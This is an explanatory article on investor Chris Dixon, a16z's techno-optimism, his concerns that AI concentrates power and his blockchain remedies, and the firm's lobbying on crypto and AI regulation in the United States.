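# Chris Dixon, a16z's techno-optimism and the firm's policy on AI and crypto

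## Who is Chris Dixon, and how does he fit into a16z's techno-optimism?

Chris Dixon is an American technology investor and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. He built the firm's crypto funds and still leads them, though they have been called a16z Frontier since October 2026. Andreessen is a leading advocate of techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that society should speed it up. Dixon shares much of that optimism, but he also warns that AI is concentrating money and power in a few companies, and he proposes open-source AI and blockchains to counter this. The two men run a fund together and have argued for the same crypto bill, so it is easy to attribute one man's opinions to the other.

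### From machine learning to crypto

Dixon began as a hobbyist programmer in the 1980s and worked in quantitative finance before he started companies, according to the career summary in a16z's *Chris Dixon* (2025). He cofounded SiteAdvisor, a web-safety service that McAfee bought, and then Hunch, a machine-learning recommendation service that eBay bought in 2011. In an interview on the Pioneer podcast from around the end of 2020, he recalled selling Hunch partly because he thought he was late to AI, a belief he by then found ridiculous. Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, had not worked when Hunch tried them.

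Dixon joined a16z in 2013. In the same interview, he was very bullish on AI but said he no longer worked on it because he expected many of the benefits to go to incumbents rather than startups. He therefore believed that AI favors big companies before ChatGPT existed, and at the time this was a reason to invest in crypto instead.

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, and no company can change its rules alone. A token is a unit on such a record that people can own and trade, and it can carry rights or rewards. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Its issuer normally keeps reserves to back it, but in a16z crypto's joint interview *Marc Andreessen & Chris Dixon*, Dixon described Terra-Luna as a supposed stablecoin with no dollars behind it, whose value depended on the token itself. An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters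 (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download. Fully open-source AI also publishes the code and data that others would need to reproduce the model.

The crypto business grew fast. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund*, reports that the first fund, in 2018, was $350 million and the 2022 fund was $4.5 billion. The fifth fund, in May 2026, was $2.2 billion, less than half the size of the 2022 fund, and brought the total to $9.8 billion. That month a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the new fund was "100% dedicated" to crypto entrepreneurs. On 22 October Dixon announced that it would also back startups in other new technologies, and he changed the name from a16z Crypto to a16z Frontier.

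Dixon calls this an expansion, and Grigera Naón calls it a reversal of the May statement. Both descriptions are accurate, because the firm says it will keep investing in crypto and lobbying for crypto rules, but a fund that may buy robotics companies is no longer a dedicated crypto fund. a16z Crypto had already widened its investing by June, when it led a $33 million round for Ornn, which develops financial products for the AI computing market. Rival crypto investors, including Paradigm and Haun Ventures, had also widened their scope. Prompted by the new name, Tomlin (2026) reviewed the firm's old forecasts in *A16z’s crypto predictions aged like milk* and judged that they had held up badly.

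### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen, who co-wrote the early web browser Mosaic and cofounded Netscape, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. It consists largely of one-sentence declarations of belief, but it does make an argument.

Andreessen's argument starts from the claim that everything good depends on economic growth, which he says has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are falling and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only source that can last.

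In Andreessen's view, markets then steer the technology. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can gather it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces and society gets the rest, and he concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by nature. Dixon's worries begin with how the creators divide their 2% among themselves and how much power that share gives them, which the estimate doesn't address.

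Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Falling prices leave people with money to spend on new things, which creates new work and new inventions, and the cycle repeats. He wants people to push this cycle along deliberately, which he calls accelerationism.

Andreessen's most dramatic case is AI, which he expects to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He infers that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that could have been prevented by AI that was never built "a form of murder". This argument needs two premises that the Manifesto does not defend: that faster AI would save more lives than it ended, and that failing to build something that would save a person is morally the same as killing them. Accepting everything he says about growth does not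 commit a reader to either premise.

Finally, Andreessen lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a six-decade campaign against technology under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially angry about the precautionary principle, the rule that nobody should introduce a new technology until someone has shown it to be harmless. His list also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (companies bending regulation to their own advantage). But he goes on to criticize people as well, saying that those who hold these ideas suffer from resentment and rage.

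### What critics said, and what Andreessen answered

The Manifesto drew criticism at once. VentureBeat described its rhetoric as grandiose. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) argued that it was both of these things, which Andreessen had explicitly denied. The political objection is plainly right, because the essay rejects a universal basic income and lists socialism among its enemies.

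The economist Joshua Gans objected to the Manifesto's opening, where Andreessen presents pessimism about technology as a set of lies. Gans argued that people who like technology less than Andreessen does have different preferences and are not lying, and that someone who loves markets should hesitate to tell people their preferences are wrong. *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, on the blog Noahpinion, endorsed the Manifesto as a useful jolt after a gloomy decade, but restated the idea because Andreessen's version did not quite match the author's own.

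Andreessen answered several of the objections in an interview around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in late 2023 (Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*). The interviewer had not yet found a word in the Manifesto that he disagreed with, so he did little to challenge the answers.

Andreessen answered the charge of utopianism by saying that people, including technologists, are flawed, and that improvement comes through small changes at the margin. This fairly describes how he thinks change happens, but it is harder to reconcile with the Manifesto's hopes for a population of fifty billion and prices near zero.

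When asked to defend the line about preventable deaths, Andreessen turned to nuclear power. He said the United States could have built a clean electric grid decades ago, but regulators stopped it. Meanwhile, millions of people a year die from the smoke of wood and other fuels that they burn indoors. Nobody blames these deaths on caution, he argued, but they are as real as shootings, and so are the deaths that would result if slowing AI delayed medical advances. This is a serious point, and critics of new technology do often ignore such hidden harms. But the harms of a technology that does not exist yet are just as hidden, so his argument is a reason to count both kinds and does not show which is larger. Andreessen granted that every new technology, from fire onward, brings risks. He proposed going ahead and dealing with the harms along the way, which works only for harms that people can survive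 and correct.

He also compared his opponents to the supporters of American alcohol prohibition, who included Baptists, who sincerely thought drink was evil, and bootleggers, who stood to profit from a ban. In AI, he said, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in doom, and the bootleggers are a few large companies hoping for rules that only they can afford to follow. That may be true, but a danger can be real even when somebody profits from the warning.

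Andreessen was more relaxed about economics. One critic had called the Manifesto a hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics, and Andreessen agreed only that it was a hodgepodge. He said most of it would have suited Clinton-era Democrats. The columnist Ezra Klein had called him a "reactionary futurist". Andreessen said that he admired Klein's criticism of overloaded industrial policy, but that Klein always stopped just short of the right conclusion.

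### Where Dixon fits

The Manifesto does not mention crypto or blockchains. Fortune (2023) found this strange, since a16z had launched its $4.5 billion crypto fund only the year before and Dixon was about to publish a book on blockchains, and it raised the possibility of an intellectual rift. Later events do not support this. In the joint interview, which a16z posted on 31 July 2026, Andreessen defended crypto at length and said that his 2014 article on Bitcoin had held up well.

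It is harder to tell how much of the Manifesto Dixon accepts. The best evidence is *a16z Frontier* (2026), the essay he published under his handle cdixon to announce the new name. He writes that people today are lucky to be living through such rapid change, and links the phrase to "AI Will Save the World", Andreessen's earlier essay against fears of AI catastrophe. Near the end, he writes that some of the most important waves of technology are still ahead, and links this to the Manifesto. He also names Andreessen, Horowitz and the general partners Eddy Lazzarin and Guy Wuollet as co-leaders of the fund.

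That shows friendliness toward the Manifesto but not much more. The essay has many links, eleven of them to Dixon's own old blog posts, and the term "techno-optimism" never appears in its text. Dixon appears to have published no fuller statement on the Manifesto, so the links are the evidence available. The Manifesto also formally commits only its author, since a notice on a16z's website states that posts express the views of the individuals in them and not the firm's. The firm has still kept it in circulation, and on 1 January 2026 reissued a conversation about it between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

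Dixon's sense of timing has clearly changed. In February 2025, in George and Dixon, *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (2025), he described three phases of a major technology. First, people use it to do old things more cheaply, as when a chatbot replaces a call-center worker. Then come "native" uses that were impossible before, followed by wider effects on society, such as the growth of suburbs after the car. On the internet, the first phase ran from the Mosaic browser in 1993 to about 2005, when YouTube and Facebook arrived. He thought each phase would probably take a decade for AI, and that the first might take two.

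Twenty months later he wrote that native uses would come "soon" and that early signs of a "post-AGI world" were already visible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Dixon keeps the three phases in the new essay and still says that AI has mostly done existing work faster and more cheaply. He changes only the timing, and he does not fully explain why. He had based his slower forecast on human habits and regulation. For instance, he had wanted an AI version of his own voice to read his audiobook, but both the publisher and Audible had refused. In 2026 he argues that the technology is accelerating and making software and hardware easier to create, but better models do not by themselves change a publisher's policy. Dixon had also admitted in 2025 that he tends to declare such phases over too early, and the new essay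 is an investor's announcement addressed to founders.

The two partners differ clearly in tone. In their joint interview, they discussed whether software developers should be liable for what others do with their code. Andreessen called the idea a "kill shot" and said he thought its backers were deliberately trying to destroy the industry. Dixon agreed that unlimited liability would kill open-source software, but he first set aside the case of a developer who knowingly helps a criminal, which he said nobody disputes is a crime. Dixon can be sharp too, and complained that journalists who criticized the bill had apparently not read it. But he was more willing than Andreessen to explain opponents' behavior by their circumstances, saying, for example, that the banks' outdated systems were not necessarily their fault.

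They also pick different opponents. Andreessen mostly lists ideas and the institutions that restrain technology. Dixon names no enemies in the 2026 essay, but in 2025 he criticized a handful of internet companies that he said had climbed the ladder and then kicked it away from "little tech", the firm's name for startups. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) had already turned the startups' cause into a political program. Dixon shares some of Andreessen's suspicion of safety arguments. He said AI labs had stopped publishing their work on grounds of safety, but he thought the secrecy was also very good for defending their businesses.

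Dixon and Andreessen differ more on the downsides of technology. Andreessen writes in the Manifesto that technology drives wages up and that job growth can continue forever. Dixon told Pioneer in 2020 that good software might shrink an accounting department from ten people to two. In 2025 he said that AI would disrupt jobs and that "hopefully" it would create more and better ones. He also predicted that Congress would step in, because an issue affecting tens of millions of jobs would not "be left entirely to free markets". This was more a political forecast than a call for intervention. None of these downsides appears in the essay of October 2026.

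Andreessen and Dixon both attack centralization, but they mean different things by it. In the Manifesto, Andreessen warns against central planners and states flatly that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. Dixon is concerned about private companies, which reached their position through the market.

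## Why does Dixon think AI will concentrate power, and would his remedies work?

Dixon's worry about AI extends an older complaint about the internet, which he set out in his 2024 book *Read Write Own*. In the 1990s, a musician with a website could sell songs directly to listeners. Today, he says, fewer than ten services carry 90% of internet traffic, and they keep a large share of the money that passes through them, which he calls the take rate. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that YouTube keeps about 50%, which is generous for a social network, and that Spotify keeps 30% before the record labels take their part.

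### How AI could add to the concentration

Dixon expects AI, if left on its current path, to consolidate the internet further. By his rough estimate, 90% of the new stock-market value from the internet went to startups such as Amazon and Google, while 90% of the value from smartphones went to companies that were already large. He fears that AI will be more like smartphones, because it favors companies with a lot of capital and data, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook already have both, along with the infrastructure and the users. He admitted to Cowen that he is biased, since he invests in small companies, and said that consolidation could still be very good for consumers.

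Dixon's explanation for concentration on the internet may not apply to AI, which leaves a gap in his argument. In his account, a few internet services won largely because of network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people join it, so the leader pulls further ahead. But in a February 2025 conversation with George, he said that ChatGPT and Claude do not seem to have strong network effects and that their users can switch fairly easily. He also raised the possibility of a price war. A month later he told Cowen that AI models might become a commodity that many people know how to make. If so, any concentration would have to come from the cost of training or from control over distribution. Dixon has not settled on which future he expects.

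### The broken covenant

Dixon also sees a danger that would remain even if dozens of companies could build a good model. For more than twenty years, websites have let search engines index their pages and show short extracts in return for visitors, who might see advertisements or buy subscriptions. Nobody negotiated this arrangement, which Dixon calls a covenant. Google has sometimes breached it by displaying song lyrics or Wikipedia text directly in its results. A chatbot can do the same for almost any question, and AI companies trained their models on pages that people had published expecting visitors.

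His main example is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers whose board he used to sit on. AI companies trained models on its answers and built coding tools that made many visits unnecessary. Dixon put the fall in traffic at about 80%, but he said "I don't know" first, so the figure is an estimate from memory. He thinks other sites will follow, and he fears that in five years the internet could look like American television in the 1970s, with its four channels. New sites would struggle most, because people discover them through links.

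Dixon told Cowen that he probably uses chatbots more than Google. He thinks direct answers are often better and does not blame users for wanting them. The problem is hard to solve because each reader benefits immediately from skipping a website, while the loss of websites comes later and affects everyone. When Cowen asked what a magazine like *The Atlantic* should do, Dixon doubted that any single publication could do much.

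### Protocol, corporate and blockchain networks

Dixon's remedy rests on a theory about how the design of a network determines who gets the money and the power. Dixon, in *The Read Write Own Manifesto*, an adapted excerpt from the book, distinguishes three designs:

- **Protocol networks**, such as email and the web, are open standards that no company owns. Creators keep most of the money, but nobody has a budget to improve the service.
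- **Corporate networks**, such as YouTube and Facebook, have an owner that can raise money and add features quickly. The owner can also raise fees or change the rules once people depend on the service.
- **Blockchain networks** run on shared software that sets the rules and can also hold money.

He uses the example of RSS, a format that lets people follow websites without going through a platform, to explain the difference. In 2007, a video blogger could publish through RSS and pay for hosting, or upload to YouTube for free. Investors covered YouTube's costs in the hope that it would dominate the market, but nobody did the same for RSS. A blockchain network could cover such costs with tokens, which a program called a smart contract holds and distributes under set rules. Dixon thinks such a network could subsidize its early users as YouTube did, while its software committed it to low fees.

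The commitment to low fees is only as strong as the process for changing it. Dixon writes that blockchains can establish "inviolable rules in software". Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry, disputes this in her Citation Needed review, *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*. She points out that blockchain communities regularly change their code, as Dixon acknowledges, and that a faction can capture a community's decisions.

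Cowen objected that the centralized services are better. He said YouTube's search and recommendations had improved his listening, and he asked whether monopoly profits would always let such companies innovate faster. Dixon agreed that the centralized services had won because they were better, and that decentralized projects are harder to coordinate. But he argued that open-source software improves cumulatively because programmers can reuse each other's work. He cited Linux, which began as a disorganized project on a mailing list and now runs most of the world's servers and many other devices. Linux is a good answer to Cowen, but it succeeded without a blockchain, so it is better evidence for open-source software than for tokens.

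Cowen also said that he had tried Mastodon, a decentralized social network, and disliked it. Nobody had recommended a new decentralized service to him in at least five years, he added. Dixon replied that Mastodon has design flaws and that blockchains had so far succeeded mostly in finance. He cited a Visa tracker showing $3.5 trillion of stablecoin transactions in a month, though that total doesn't separate payments for goods and services from other transfers. He said the contest in social networks might be over. That is a large concession, since social networks come first in the Manifesto's list of problems that blockchains can solve.

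### What a lower take rate can achieve

Dixon likes the writer Kevin Kelly's idea that a creator can live on a thousand loyal fans. Suppose 1,000 fans each pay $10 a month, for a total of $10,000. A network that takes 50% leaves the creator with $5,000, while one that takes 10% leaves $9,000, which is 80% more.

If AI answers remove 80% of the audience, the remaining 200 fans pay $2,000, and the creator on the 10% network keeps only $1,800. Even with no fee, the creator would keep $2,000. Moving from the 50% network to the 10% network offsets an audience loss of up to about 44%. The 80% figure comes from Dixon's guess about Stack Overflow, and paying fans are probably more loyal than people who arrive from a search engine. Still, lower fees cannot replace lost visitors, so Dixon also backs new ways to pay creators.

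### Story Protocol, Gensyn and World

Story Protocol is the project that most directly addresses the covenant problem. A creator registers an image, video or song on a blockchain and sets terms for its use, such as letting anyone remix it in return for 10% of the revenue. The record mirrors a legal agreement under existing copyright law. Dixon complains that only large companies can now get paid when their work is used to train AI, as when OpenAI paid the image library Shutterstock $100 million. He wants small creators to have the same chance.

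But a registry cannot by itself make an AI company pay. It relies on copyright law, and Dixon acknowledged in 2025 that the law had not settled whether a model copies its training data or learns from it. If courts decide that it only learns, AI companies could use published work without a license and would have little reason to accept a creator's terms. Dixon expects Congress to write a compromise, and Story's value depends heavily on the terms of that compromise. In June 2026 Story's foundation relaunched as the DATA Foundation (2026), with a focus on the shortage of AI training data. The change brings the project closer to AI companies' needs, but its benefit to creators depends on how much those companies pay them through it.

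Gensyn addresses computing power. Dixon compared it to Airbnb: a startup submits a computing job, and the network distributes it among people with spare machines. The company has raised over $80 million from investors including a16z, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026). Its first flagship product, however, is Delphi, a prediction market where people bet on events and AI models decide who won. Gensyn (2026) announced the launch on 22 April. Binance gives the same date for Delphi's start on the main network, where trades involve real money, but The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* gives a date some weeks later. Gensyn's token launched on 29 April.

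Delphi uses Gensyn's software, which makes a model produce identical results on different machines, so anyone can rerun it and check the answer. A customer who rents a stranger's computer needs a similar way to check the work. But Delphi is a betting market, and its success would not show that Gensyn can offer startups a cheaper place to train models.

World has the most users of the three. Its football-sized device, the Orb, scans a person's irises and issues a cryptographic proof that they are a unique human. They can then use this proof on other services without handing over a photograph. The World Foundation raised $52.5 million in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026). Eightco (2026), one of the investors, said that more than 39 million people had joined World and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million.

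World's 18 million verified people are about 1.8% of its goal of a billion. The share was also below 2% the previous November, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026), which reported job cuts at World's developer, investigations and restrictions in several countries, and doubts about whether the Orb can earn steady revenue. Business customers have been easier to win. In April, World made its protocol open source so that any app could use it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Nusca's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) reported that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, adopted it in October to keep out impostors. Bain's crypto arm is also an investor in World, so Bain's adoption is weaker evidence of demand than Zoom's.

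World responds to the real problem of telling humans from bots online, but it does not address the concentration of power. Proving that a visitor is human does not bring visitors back to websites or make models cheaper to train. World's cofounder, Sam Altman, also runs OpenAI, one of the companies whose chatbots broke the covenant. If World became the standard way to prove that one is human, Altman would have a leading role both in a company that contributes to the problem and in the one that offers the remedy.

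### Could blockchains pay for frontier models?

Training the most advanced models requires thousands of chips that exchange data almost instantly. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, puts the delays at a few millionths of a second and says this requirement is why frontier training is concentrated among a handful of data-center operators. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 over home connections, which are far slower, would take 5,000 years with ordinary methods.

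Engineers get around this by having each computer work alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its results, and by compressing what it sends. These methods waste some computing power, but Epoch AI concludes that slow connections probably won't prevent larger runs. The obstacle is gathering enough computers. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models. The amount they used was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but Epoch AI still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

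The best demonstration so far came in March 2026, when *Covenant-72B* presented a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (here, fragments of text), using computers that anyone could contribute. A reward system paid the contributors and encouraged honest work. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, within the range of earlier decentralized runs. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, judged the model's performance equal to that of LLaMA2, which Facebook released in 2023. That is a real achievement for strangers working over the internet, but the model was still years behind the frontier.

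A blockchain does not make this computation cheaper, but it can attract people who will pay for it. Bitcoin is a good precedent for Dixon. Its rewards persuaded thousands of separate owners to buy the equipment that secures it, which Epoch AI values at about $30 billion, roughly enough to build a data center that could train a frontier model. But Bitcoin miners receive an asset with an established market, while contributors to an open model need their tokens to be worth something even though anyone can download the model for free. So tokens might help finance an open frontier model, but only if somebody finds a lasting source of income for it.

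For now, the practical alternative to closed models is open-weight models from companies that can afford to train them. Dixon told Cowen that strong open-source AI is the one issue he would pick to make the future of AI better. He also thinks the current supply is fragile, because companies often withhold the training data and could stop releasing models at any time.

Cowen tested this remedy by asking whether Peru would still have a government of its own if it one day handed its schools, treasury and defense to foreign AI systems. Dixon replied that Peruvians could download an open model and adapt it. Cowen answered that a poor country would still need a foreign firm, perhaps the AI company itself, to install and run the system. "These are hard questions," Dixon said, and he granted that the producers of such systems would gain immense power. Safety objections aside, open weights would give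 Peru some protection, because no supplier can withdraw or secretly alter a model that the country has already downloaded. But Peru would still depend on others for expertise, chips and newer models.

### Dixon's financial interest and the firm's record

a16z has invested in all three of the projects that Dixon recommends. He said so openly in the conversation with George, and a legal notice below the transcript states that a16z acts in its own financial interest when it invests in tokens, and not necessarily in the interests of other holders. White's complaint concerns the book, which she says repeatedly praises companies that a16z has backed without disclosing the investments. She also notes that Dixon leaves out a16z's own part in building the Big Tech companies he condemns.

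White agrees with Dixon that a few companies have too much control over the web, but disputes his claim that only blockchains can fix it. He treats RSS as dead, but she uses it daily and points out that much of podcasting runs on it. RSS's survival matters because Dixon's case for blockchains assumes that new protocol networks can no longer succeed. She also says he names no blockchain project that provides a non-speculative service at scale. The closest he comes is Helium, another a16z investment, which pays people in tokens to run wireless transmitters at home. White put its usage fees at around $1,150 a month, at a time when investors valued the company at $1.2 billion.

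By 2025, according to Dixon, Helium had hundreds of thousands of installed transmitters and offered a phone plan for $20 a month, compared with $70 at Verizon. White's figure is therefore out of date, but Dixon did not say how many people had bought the plan. Stablecoins are a better answer to her challenge, although they do little for the creators and small websites he wants to protect.

The firm's forecasts are another reason for caution. Tomlin recalls Dixon writing in 2022 that "we are now entering the golden era of web3", meaning a blockchain-based internet. Dixon has since spoken of how valuable a billion daily crypto users would be, but a16z estimated in 2025 that there were 40 to 70 million monthly users. Arianna Simpson, another partner, expected games like Axie Infinity, which later collapsed, to bring in hundreds of millions of users or more. Horowitz lost a bet that 10% of Americans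 would be using Bitcoin monthly by 2019. This record makes the firm's predictions about crypto less credible, but it has little bearing on Dixon's account of the covenant, which does not depend on blockchains.

Dixon told George that he does not claim to have the only answer and that "it doesn't have to be a crypto-based solution". Congress could require payment for training data, for example, or AI companies could agree to share revenue with the sites they use.

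The fund's move beyond crypto is awkward for the firm, because Ali Yahya, then a partner, mocked "fair weather" investors in 2023 for chasing AI. But the move does not settle whether Dixon's solution works, because investors choose technologies for their expected returns, while his argument is about their benefits to society. A network that keeps only 10% of the money could be very good for creators and still be a poor investment.

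## What has a16z sought from the US government on crypto and AI, and what has it won?

a16z's founders set out their political program on 5 July 2024 in *The Little Tech Agenda*. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that bad government policy had become the "#1 threat" to startups. In their account, large companies lobby for rules that protect their position and that new competitors cannot cope with. The founders objected to the way regulators were treating blockchain and AI startups, and to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. They promised to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party or of their views on anything else.

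Andreessen Horowitz has a financial stake in the companies it advocates for. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), its submission to the federal government, asked for policy that puts startups first and described the firm as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. The firm has also gained the kind of access that its founders complain about in others. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, is regularly the first outside call for White House officials and senior Republican aides who are considering moves on AI. This is good evidence of access, but it does not show which decisions the firm changed.

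### When is a token a security?

The central dispute in crypto policy is over which tokens are securities. Under a 1946 Supreme Court test, an arrangement is generally a security if people put money into a common venture and expect to profit from somebody else's work. Anyone who sells securities must normally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and make disclosures, because the people running a venture know things that buyers don't. Most of those duties don't apply if a token is a commodity instead. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and other derivatives, but it has little power over ordinary sales of commodities.

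Dixon thinks this produces perverse results. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto boss isn’t backing down*, that he could create a "Chris coin" with no purpose or effort behind it and face no legal trouble, but that he would be in trouble if he built a game around it. The law is more consistent than he suggests, since it exists to make insiders share what they know, and a coin without a team has no such insiders. But he is right that it does little to discourage speculation, and that the tokens it burdens are the ones somebody is trying to make useful.

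Dixon's own lobbying has focused on insiders who sell early. He told Albergotti that he went to Washington a lot in 2023, and that people there were always surprised when he asked for long lockups, which are periods when investors may not sell their tokens. He praised a draft House bill that would have locked up tokens for years, until projects met certain targets.

Lockups would probably hurt a16z less than they would a short-term trader. When Albergotti suggested that scheduled token sales had returned a lot of money to the first crypto fund, Dixon said he was very constrained in what he could say, but that the crypto funds had held 94% of their tokens. That figure doesn't show what the other 6% earned. Still, Dixon was asking for a rule that would bind his own firm and give small buyers some protection from insiders who sell at the peak.

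### One crypto law passed and one stalled

Congress has passed one of the two major crypto laws that a16z wanted. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, so a coin like Terra-Luna could not qualify. Issuers must also report their reserves monthly and may not pay interest to holders.

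The second is the market-structure bill, the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (CLARITY Act), which the House passed in July 2025. It would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the CFTC. A token could start under the SEC and move to the CFTC once its network was certified as a "mature blockchain system". The bill would also create registration categories for crypto exchanges, brokers and dealers, and exempt some decentralized finance from regulation.

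This approach fits Dixon's theory that a network's design determines who has power over it. A young project depends on its founders, so buyers need disclosure, while a mature one is supposed to run without its founders. The weakness is that a faction could capture the network after certification, as Molly White warns can happen to blockchain communities. Token holders might then face insiders with power over the network again, with fewer rules to protect them.

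The Senate has not passed the bill. In July 2026, negotiators were still arguing over how to divide authority between the SEC and the CFTC, according to *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (PYMNTS, 2026). Dixon and Andreessen argued for the bill in their joint interview that month. The bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) reports a study by DefiLlama Research and the crypto exchange Bybit that rated passage before then as possible but unlikely.

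The CFTC is preparing a partial substitute for the bill. Chairman Michael Selig said on 20 August that if the bill did not advance, he would tell his staff to propose crypto rules under the agency's existing powers. According to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), these rules could let exchanges offer crypto trading with borrowed money under CFTC supervision. They would not settle which tokens are securities, and the SEC has been slower. According to Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues' *White House Reportedly Plans Crypto and Prediction Markets Gathering* (2026), the SEC reportedly canceled a vote on 14 August on whether to propose "Regulation Crypto", a special set of rules for selling certain tokens. Future commissioners can also rewrite agency rules, which is one reason the industry wants a statute.

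Dixon formally advises the CFTC as one of 35 members of its Innovation Advisory Committee. The agency named the members in February 2026 (Markets Media's *CFTC Names Innovation Advisory Committee Members* (2026)). Two are professors, and the others run or represent exchanges, crypto companies, betting firms, investment firms and industry associations. Selig formed the panel while the Trump administration was cutting advisory committees elsewhere (Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* (2026)).

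Selig spoke about the substitute rules at the committee's first meeting, where several participants backed the CLARITY Act but urged the CFTC not to wait for it. Cooley does not identify the speakers, so these views cannot be attributed to Dixon. Selig also described plans for a regulated market in computing capacity, the field in which Dixon's fund had recently backed Ornn. Advisory committees are meant to draw on the expertise of people with interests at stake, but this one has few members who would argue against the industry.

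### From SB 1047 to preemption

The firm's first large fight over AI was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state attorney general could have sued them if their negligence led to a catastrophe. a16z campaigned against the bill, saying it would make developers of open models responsible for what other people did with those models. Hardly any startups spent $100 million on a training run, so the harm to Little Tech would have been mostly indirect. The firm feared that larger developers would stop releasing the open models that startups build on.

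Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by cost and size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. His objection was close to a16z's preference for regulating uses of AI. The firm got the result it wanted but can't claim all the credit, because OpenAI, Meta and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had also opposed the bill. The victory was short-lived. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York then adopted its own law, the RAISE Act.

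A federal law could end these state fights by preempting state laws, which means replacing them with a national standard. Supporters say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China, but Congress has not passed preemption so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

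By June 2026 the goal was more modest. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

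### The open-weight dispute of 2026

On open-weight models, a16z was trying to keep a freedom developers already had. The dispute began in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world. White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it by distillation, or using one model's outputs to improve another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese labs that release such models. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models.

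On 24 July a16z signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 companies and organizations. The signature is firmer evidence of the firm's position than its partners' essays and podcasts. The signatories accept that nobody can recall a model after its release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models concentrate risk in a few places where a breach or hidden fault would do great damage. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and punish illegal copying without restricting distillation in general.

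Two days later the firm posted a conversation (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini 2026, in *Ben Horowitz*) in which Horowitz defended open models and considered what would happen if a few labs came to dominate AI. The firm's lobbying comes closest here to Dixon's argument about centralization, and it also serves the firm's investments. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* put the share of open-source developers who build with Chinese tools at 80%. If that is even roughly right, a sudden ban would have hurt many startups of the kind a16z funds.

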